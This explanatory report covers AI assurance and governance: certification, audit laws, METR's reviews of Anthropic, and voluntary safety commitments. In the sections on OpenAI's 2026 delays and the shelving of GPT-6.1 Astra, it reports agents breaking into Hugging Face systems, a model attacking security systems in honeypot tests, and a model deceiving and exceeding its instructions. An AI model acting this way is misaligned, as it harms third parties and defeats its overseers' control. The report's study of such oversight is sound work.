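ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have a policy on AI, give named people responsibility for it, assess the risks and the effects on people, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and information for users. The organisation can leave out controls that don't apply to it if it explains why.

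Suppose the insurer's own procedure is to test its chatbot every quarter on 300 old customer questions and to investigate if more than 2% of the answers are wrong. The auditors would ask for the last four test reports. If one was missing, or showed a 5% error rate that staff had not investigated, the auditors would record a failure to comply. They would not normally test the chatbot themselves or judge whether 2% was low enough, so a firm with a mediocre chatbot could pass if it kept careful records.

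Each certificate also covers only a defined scope. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that it had an accredited certificate for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers rent AI models. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. If the insurer rents a model through Bedrock, the certificate covers how AWS manages the service, but it may not cover the model's training, which a different company may have done.

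ISO's survey for 2024 gives no total for certificates to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, so claims about how widely firms have adopted it are hard to check. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives the figures for 16 other standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for quality management and 96,709 for information security. The omission is understandable because ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023.

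Certification has no official price, since certifiers compete for business and quote for each client. The bill depends mainly on how many days the auditors need. At an assumed £1,000 a day, a small firm that needed six days for the first audit and two for each of the next two surveillance audits would pay £10,000 over three years. The staff time to write the procedures and keep the records could easily cost more.

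### Regulatory markets

Certification leaves the firm to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the acceptable level and private companies work out how to achieve it. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They first published the idea in 2019.

Proponents of independent auditors and certifiers see two problems with existing approaches. Legislators and officials can't turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough. Industry and standards bodies can, but the public has not chosen them to make decisions that involve values as well as engineering. For example, an ISO technical report on bias in AI offers statistical measures of unfair treatment. Courts and regulators have traditionally decided what counts as unlawful discrimination, using legislation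 and past cases, and they answer to the public in a way that an ISO committee does not.

In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate. Every car company would have to hire one of these regulators, which could write rules, demand data from the cars and fine the company. One regulator might use machine learning to spot risky driving before it caused a crash. The government would compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients, and suspend or revoke a regulator's licence if its clients' cars crashed too often.

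Car companies could choose the cheapest or most efficient regulator and switch if they found a better one. Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on cost but not on how far they protect the public, because the licence sets the same level of protection for all of them. They hope this competition will attract investment in better ways of checking AI, which they doubt the public sector will build.

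The plan works best if the government can measure the outcome, as it can by counting car crashes every month. Hadfield and Clark also apply the plan to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon, where the government can't wait for attacks and compare the totals. An expert group would license companies that try to break a model's safeguards, and would judge whether each company's work justified "high confidence" that the model was safe from such misuse.

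The experts who license private regulators would need to know about as much as the regulators do. They might have to attack an approved model themselves to check whether a cheap regulator had missed something. If they couldn't recognise poor work, developers could choose the least demanding regulator with little risk that it would lose its licence. UK AISI and CAISI already do similar testing, so a private market for testing frontier models would probably still need a strong public institute.

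A government can instead set numerical targets, as Hadfield and Clark report China has done. A Chinese technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody yet knows how this affects the quality and cost of the systems. Such targets make licensing decisions easier, but a developer can train its model to do well on the kind of question in the test.

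### American laws on audits and verifiers

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), annual audits will start in 2028 for developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

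Much of the audit will cover whether the developer follows its own plan. The law requires each large developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, and to comply with it. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company could set lenient thresholds and still pass, though it would have to publish them.

A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the company would probably worry more about the bad publicity.

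California has set up a voluntary system of AI auditing, in which companies can choose whether to hire an auditor. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the text of the law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. By January 2028, a state agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending any that have conflicts of interest, poor security or inadequate records.

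The bill lost its main incentive for developers on its way through the legislature. In an early draft, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of these bodies had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Someone suing over an injury would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not as conclusive. This protects injured people if a certifier is lax, but it gives developers less reason to pay for rigorous certification.

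From January 2029, a companion law will prohibit unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws. Overseeing auditors is cheaper than checking every product, but the state agency still expected an earlier version of the law to cost it between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with more required audits. She added that safety audits work best when auditors have a defined set of expectations to check against. OpenAI welcomed the laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessment.

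Other states have gone less far. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for verification organisations, reports that Virginia ordered a study of them in April and that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot. In Congress, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to create a competitive market of verifiers for frontier models.

### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

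The British government decided in September 2025 to start with the people who check AI systems. It had consulted assurance firms and their customers and found four main problems, which the accountants' body ICAEW summarises as quality, skills, access to information and the pace of change in AI.

Quality is the hardest of these for a buyer to deal with. If the insurer gets quotes of £5,000 and £50,000 for an independent check of its chatbot, it has no good way to tell whether the expensive firm is ten times as thorough. It may well choose the cheap one, and careful firms then struggle to charge enough to cover their costs. Even a skilled assessor may fail if the developer won't disclose how it trained and tested the model.

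DSIT considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It put individuals first and treated the other two as longer-term aims, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Wiggin (2025), another law firm, quotes the government's explanation that the market was too new to write general requirements for assurance firms' practices and skills.

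UKAS could still go ahead with ISO/IEC 42001, because auditors have decades of experience with management systems. There is much less agreement on how to test an AI system's behaviour, and officially certifying the wrong method could keep that method in use for years. But delaying certification makes it harder for the insurer to choose an assessor. A code of ethics may help the insurer avoid a dishonest assessor, but it doesn't show whether an honest one is using a good test.

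The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance tools and methods. That is roughly 1% of what the industry added to the economy in 2024, so it can pay for prototypes and pilots but will not transform the market. DSIT forecasts that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country overcomes the barriers to adopting AI.

In June 2026 DSIT launched a consortium to build the profession, led by BCS, the professional body for computing. The other members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In its first year the consortium is to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for the information assessors need. It will also recommend data standards and ways to expand the profession. A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* described the code, the framework and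 the work on information access as still under way.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to support this market through its Inspect software and by helping to set the requirements for evaluators of critical infrastructure. If Inspect became common, a new assurance firm could hire people who already knew how to use it. They think Britain will need domestic firms to evaluate critical infrastructure. Once UKAS had certified such firms, government buyers could choose suppliers from a list, and the firms could use the certificate to win private customers.

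This plan could avoid DSIT's difficulty, because requirements for one kind of evaluation are easier to write than requirements for the whole industry. For example, an electricity company could ask for an evaluator that has shown it can test whether an agent obeys limits on what the agent may switch off. The institute would first have to learn a lot about power networks, since its experience is mostly with frontier models. The institute already has some role in the market. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* names UK AISI and the National Physical Laboratory as the leaders of the roadmap's measurement work.

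### Auditors paid by their clients

An auditor that fails too many of the companies it examines may lose business. This objection applies to ISO certificates, Illinois's compulsory audits and regulatory markets, because in all of them the company being examined chooses and pays the examiner.

Good evidence on independent auditing comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there and published the results in 2013. Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

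For about half of the plants, the researchers changed the rules by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund, and having other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

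The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are hired and paid can corrupt their reports. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers made the changes together. The remedy may be harder to apply to AI. A second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but an audit of a developer's safety culture depends on interviews and judgement, so two honest auditors might disagree.

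The California laws contain milder remedies. A verification organisation may charge its client a market rate but can't agree to a fee that depends on the result. The companion law bars an auditor from seeking or accepting a job with a client during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Earlier versions would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit and barred auditors from examining a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law instead bans any interest that could reasonably impair an auditor's independence.

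Illinois and California both let developers choose their own auditors. A state could instead adopt the method of the Gujarat reform by collecting a fee from each developer and randomly assigning it an auditor from an approved list. Random assignment would be difficult at first because there are only a handful of large developers and few people qualified to audit them. Spot checks by a testing institute would be easier to introduce, and auditors would know that the institute might repeat their work.

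Another partial remedy comes from US law on financial audits, which since 2002 has required listed companies to make a committee of independent directors, not the managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. The board committees in the White House Accord could do the same for AI audits.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Even an auditor with no financial conflict needs to see the evidence. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In one part, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. It based this on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities.

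In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

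METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

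A reviewer who has only a report can notice what is missing and judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. METR, however, could not check Anthropic's account against the company's logs. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have asked for such records, but would not have had to decide whether the models were dangerous.

METR's access to Anthropic's private information has varied. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report using an unredacted copy and other private material. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

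Access to extensive private data let METR examine Anthropic's claims about AI systems that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

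METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they can't check how METR weighed the missing evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

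## Whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments

METR could ask Anthropic for evidence, but for most of the promises AI companies have made since 2023, outsiders have had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. The record is patchy but long enough to test the four views of who should lead, since they imply different predictions.

Supporters of developer-led standards expect companies to keep most of their promises, including some expensive ones. Advocates of mandatory rules expect companies to keep the cheap promises and drop the expensive ones when a rival gets ahead. Supporters of independent auditing expect companies to comply where an outsider checks. Those who want testing institutes to lead expect companies to follow precise advice from a body that tests their models, but to interpret vague promises to suit themselves. These predictions overlap, so a company that drops an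 expensive, vague and unaudited promise is doing what three of the four groups would expect.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. The commitments were meant to last until laws on the same issues took effect. The White House did not set up a system to monitor whether the companies kept them.

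*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The whole team then settled any disagreements. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

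The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did much better on some commitments than on others:

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including privacy and harm to children | 55% |
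| Share information on risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers, with outside help (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft and leaks | 23% |

The top score overstates companies' performance, because those that made no audio or images got most of those points automatically. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US testing institute access to their models. This fits the institute-led view fairly well, since the institute gave the two companies a specific way to keep a vague promise.

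The score for protecting model weights is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give the software company Palantir full marks in their detailed results but zero in their summary, which reports an average of 17%. In both versions, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

### What public evidence can miss

A company that scored zero for security may still guard its model weights well and prefer not to explain how. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also train few models of their own, so they have little to guard. However, for each of the three security questions, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

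The method can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Vague wording made such judgements difficult. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the answers, compared with about half if they had answered at random.

More fundamentally, the scores can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that was already testing its own models by attacking them in early 2023 got the same point as one that started because of the pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched what the first group was already doing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%.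 Membership might help companies keep their commitments, but the Forum's members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write reports and more journalists asking for them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check, agreeing to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's plan for severe risks. It should set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what safeguards it will add. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies signed later.

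Three of the original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By the March 2025 edition, 12 companies had one. Several had published theirs in the weeks around the Paris deadline, so the deadline probably helped.

METR's December 2025 edition lists the same number, 12 of the 20 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai.

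A company can also publish a framework without saying when it would halt both development and release of a model. In December 2025 METR found that all 12 published frameworks described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development, but only six companies did both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a firm from the United Arab Emirates. Fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore put the central promise they made at Seoul fully in writing. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, so it is not a neutral observer, but anyone can check its count against the documents.

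Frameworks written since then are weaker evidence of voluntary behaviour, because California and the EU have begun to require them or something similar. OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May to explain how its practices fitted those rules.

### Rewriting the promise

Companies can revise the safety frameworks they write for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

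In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Future of Life Institute reported that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, which its reviewers called a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

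The companies' reasoning has some merit, since a pause may protect hardly anyone if a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month. But a pledge to pause unilaterally is only useful if the company keeps it despite competition. Conditional pledges also depend on one another. Suppose two developers each promise to stop at a certain threshold unless the other continues. Both keep their word whether they both stop or both continue, so an outsider could not predict which would happen from the text of the promises alone.

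Other changes were smaller. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. Google DeepMind expanded its framework in September 2025 to cover models that manipulate people or act against their developers' intentions. A company can add risks to its framework and still weaken its commitments on how it will respond to them.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

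In the summer of 2026, OpenAI strengthened its security, monitoring and alignment (its work to keep models acting as intended). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published on 18 August, gives two reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. The company also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was still developing, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

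OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks to isolate its training computers better and expand its monitoring. OpenAI delayed some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. The company was also rewriting the framework itself.

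On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first model it had put at that level, and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some of the evidence came from "honeypot" tests, which give a model a very hard task and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Astra never tried to attack them, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of tests that simulated the original cyber test.

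OpenAI's delay is a fairly good example of a company keeping a promise. Its 2025 framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company planned to release it, and OpenAI delayed work to put them in place. But OpenAI also chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were sufficient. Only days before the August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had no good way to tell.

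### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception in the company's tests and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them.

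No law required OpenAI to do this. It had paid to train the model, and both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public, when investors would look closely at new products. The eventual cost is hard to estimate, partly because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Even so, the decision is some of the best evidence for the developer-led view, because OpenAI found a problem that outsiders could hardly have known about and gave up a flagship release over it.

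It is still only one decision, and the government's action against Anthropic in June had given OpenAI another reason to be careful. The public can also learn about a model that a company shelves, but may never find out if a company quietly lowers its bar and releases a model that should have failed.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI with restraint but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. OpenAI had kept its freedom to decide otherwise, which strengthens the argument. A company that stops when it thinks stopping is wise may behave very well, but other developers can't plan around its judgment as they could around a firm promise.

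### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes the best-known grades of company practice. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine developers, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

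Anthropic scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index, with 2.66 out of 4 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The best grade for sharing information was a B+, and the best for "existential safety", which covers plans to keep control of far more capable AI, was a D+.

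The index covers far more than whether companies keep promises, so a company's grade can differ a good deal from its record on promises. Anthropic earned the best grade in the year it withdrew its pledge to pause. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they could not have broken them. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and had gradually reversed those bans since 2024.

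The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C came from seven Cs or from a mixture of As and Fs. An organisation that thinks AI companies are reckless chose the panel. The reviewers are well qualified, but a different panel might have graded more kindly. OpenAI's pauses and the GPT-6.1 decision came after the June cut-off, so the grades don't reflect them.

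### Lessons from the chemical industry

AI companies have been making voluntary commitments for only about three years, but chemical companies have a much longer record. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the American industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. For its first decade or so, the programme did not require outside audits, and members faced few consequences for falling short.

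Any study of such a programme has to account for firms choosing whether to join. If the cleanest firms join, members will look better than non-members even if the programme achieves nothing. If firms with bad reputations join to improve their image, a useful programme could look harmful.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined Responsible Care using the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant given its size and line of business, and found that members of the programme tended to pollute more than similar firms. To avoid blaming the programme for that difference, they also compared how quickly plants reduced their emissions. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

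Comparing rates of improvement removes only part of the problem, because firms that expected trouble cutting pollution may have been keener to join. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from firms' reasons for joining. They used characteristics of other firms in the same industry, which could influence whether a firm joined but should not directly affect its own emissions. They estimated that Responsible Care raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%.

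However, a companion study by the same economists found that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants by more than half. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its staff, whereas other people suffer most of the harm from legal air pollution. If AI companies behave similarly, they will more reliably keep promises that protect themselves, such as guarding model weights, than promises that mainly protect the public.

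### Audits and ISO 14001

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found more encouraging results for ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation is run and does not limit the harm the organisation may cause. Certified plants must, however, let outside auditors in.

In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Their two-step statistical model estimated how likely each facility was to seek certification, given its past emissions, legal compliance record and other characteristics, then compared changes in emissions while correcting for that likelihood. Certified facilities cut their pollution more than the others did. Their related paper *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) found that certified facilities also complied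 better with government regulations.

The correction is only as good as the first step. If an unusually committed manager both sought the certificate and cut the pollution, and the data contained no sign of this commitment, the model's estimate of the certificate's effect would include some of the reduction that was due to the manager.

The "weak sword" of the title is the outside audit. ISO 14001 carries no fines and its audit reports are not normally public, but an auditor can refuse a certificate. A manager who knows that an auditor will ask for last quarter's records has a reason to keep them and to fix the problems they reveal. Responsible Care had no outside audit in the years these studies covered, which may well explain why its members did worse.

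The comparison is only suggestive, because other differences between the two programmes could have contributed to the result. Responsible Care applied to whole companies that wanted to belong to a trade association, whereas ISO 14001 applied to individual sites whose managers had often decided that a certificate would please customers or regulators. The programmes also started at different times and attracted different industries. The trade association does seem to have thought that checking mattered, since it began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s.

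### Which conditions go with compliance

Companies most often keep promises that are easy, specific and visible. Publishing a document by a set date is all three, yet two-fifths of the Seoul signatories had not done it by the end of 2025. Companies also keep promises more often when doing so helps their business, as reporting what a model can do does.

The evidence on promises that require companies to give up something valuable mostly favours advocates of mandatory rules. Four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause, and some openly cited competition as the reason. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are an exception, and they disprove the most cynical version of the argument, that companies never make such sacrifices for safety. But OpenAI made those decisions after a serious accident and under unusual political pressure. Nobody knows whether it would have done the same without those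 conditions, or with a competitor about to overtake it.

The evidence for audits comes mostly from industries whose harms are easier to measure than AI's. Audits probably help AI companies keep specific promises, such as restricting access to model weights. The idea that they would also make a company keep a vague promise is still a guess, and the external audits in the White House Accord depend on it.

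It is also unclear how much a testing institute adds. OpenAI and Anthropic shared information with the US institute after signing agreements with it, but they were already the two highest-scoring companies and may have signed because they were more willing to cooperate. A better test would be whether a reluctant company complies when an institute requests something burdensome, but the commitments of 2023 and 2024 provide no clear example.

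## How voluntary standards come to be enforced

A company that ignores a voluntary standard breaks no law, but buyers may refuse it contracts, insurers may deny it cover, and courts may rule against it. Lawmakers can also attach consequences to ignoring the standard. Some of these routes are about a century old and are only now reaching AI. Pressure from the White House, one of the newest routes, took two of the world's most capable models off the market in 2026, although it had little to do with any published standard.

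### Contracts and public purchasing

A buyer can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract. The insurer with the chatbot could require its developer to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and to give two weeks' notice before replacing the model. If the developer replaced the model without notice, the insurer could end the contract or sue for its losses. But a small buyer usually has to accept the developer's own terms, which tend to limit the developer's liability.

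Governments have more bargaining power, and US law gives them an unusually strong remedy. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million over security requirements that NIST had written and the Defense Department had put into its contracts. The company had given itself a score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later scored it at minus 142, and MORSECORP took almost a year to correct its own score. The case concerned ordinary computer security, but the same law would apply to an AI developer that told a federal customer it had run tests it had skipped.

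Purchasing power can also work against a safety commitment, because buyers enforce whatever they want and sometimes want fewer restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and the two sides went to court.

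### Insurance

An insurer can require customers to follow a standard, or charge them less if they do. Suppose a travel agency wants £1 million of cover for mistakes by its booking chatbot. If the chance of a full claim is 2% a year, the insurer expects to pay £20,000 a year. If regular testing would halve that chance, the insurer could offer a discount of up to £10,000 a year, which would give the agency a good reason to test.

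A few specialists sell such cover. Munich Re has insured guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Armilla, which sells policies through Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system before insuring it and can pay out if its performance later falls well below the assessed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, wrote its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. To earn a certificate, a firm must pass an audit of its controls and have its agent tested at least every quarter for faults such as false answers, leaked data and obedience to malicious prompts. Insurers use the results to help set the terms of cover.

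Many ordinary insurers are instead moving to exclude AI from their cover. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts policy wordings for much of the American industry, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some management and professional policies, broad enough to apply to almost any use of AI. These exclusions don't encourage firms to follow safety standards, because a firm that tests its chatbot every week loses the same cover as a careless one.

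Insurers have reason to be cautious about AI. They have only a few years of AI claims to learn from, and one faulty update to a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurance is also a poor way to enforce standards on the worst risks of frontier models, since no policy is large enough to pay for a catastrophe.

### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand reduced this to a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than P × L, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the insurer could spend £20,000 on tests that would cut the yearly chance of a £500,000 loss from 12% to 2%. The tests would prevent an average loss of £50,000 a year, so a court might well find the insurer careless if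 it skipped them.

Courts rarely have such exact numbers, and a published standard can help fill the gap. If hundreds of firms follow a guideline on testing chatbots, a defendant can't easily argue that the tests were impractical or that nobody had thought of the danger. A firm that followed the guideline can offer this as evidence of care.

Following industry practice is not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers therefore can't count on escaping liability by following a standard they wrote themselves.

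In the best-known AI case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal did not rely on any published AI standard. Larger cases often settle before a court can say what reasonable care requires. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued an AI companion company over her son's death. A federal judge let her negligence claim proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle the following January.

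### False claims

A firm that falsely claims to follow a standard may break the law on deception. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. It has used this power in dozens of cases against firms that falsely claimed to take part in the Privacy Shield or its predecessor, which were voluntary schemes with rules on Europeans' personal data.

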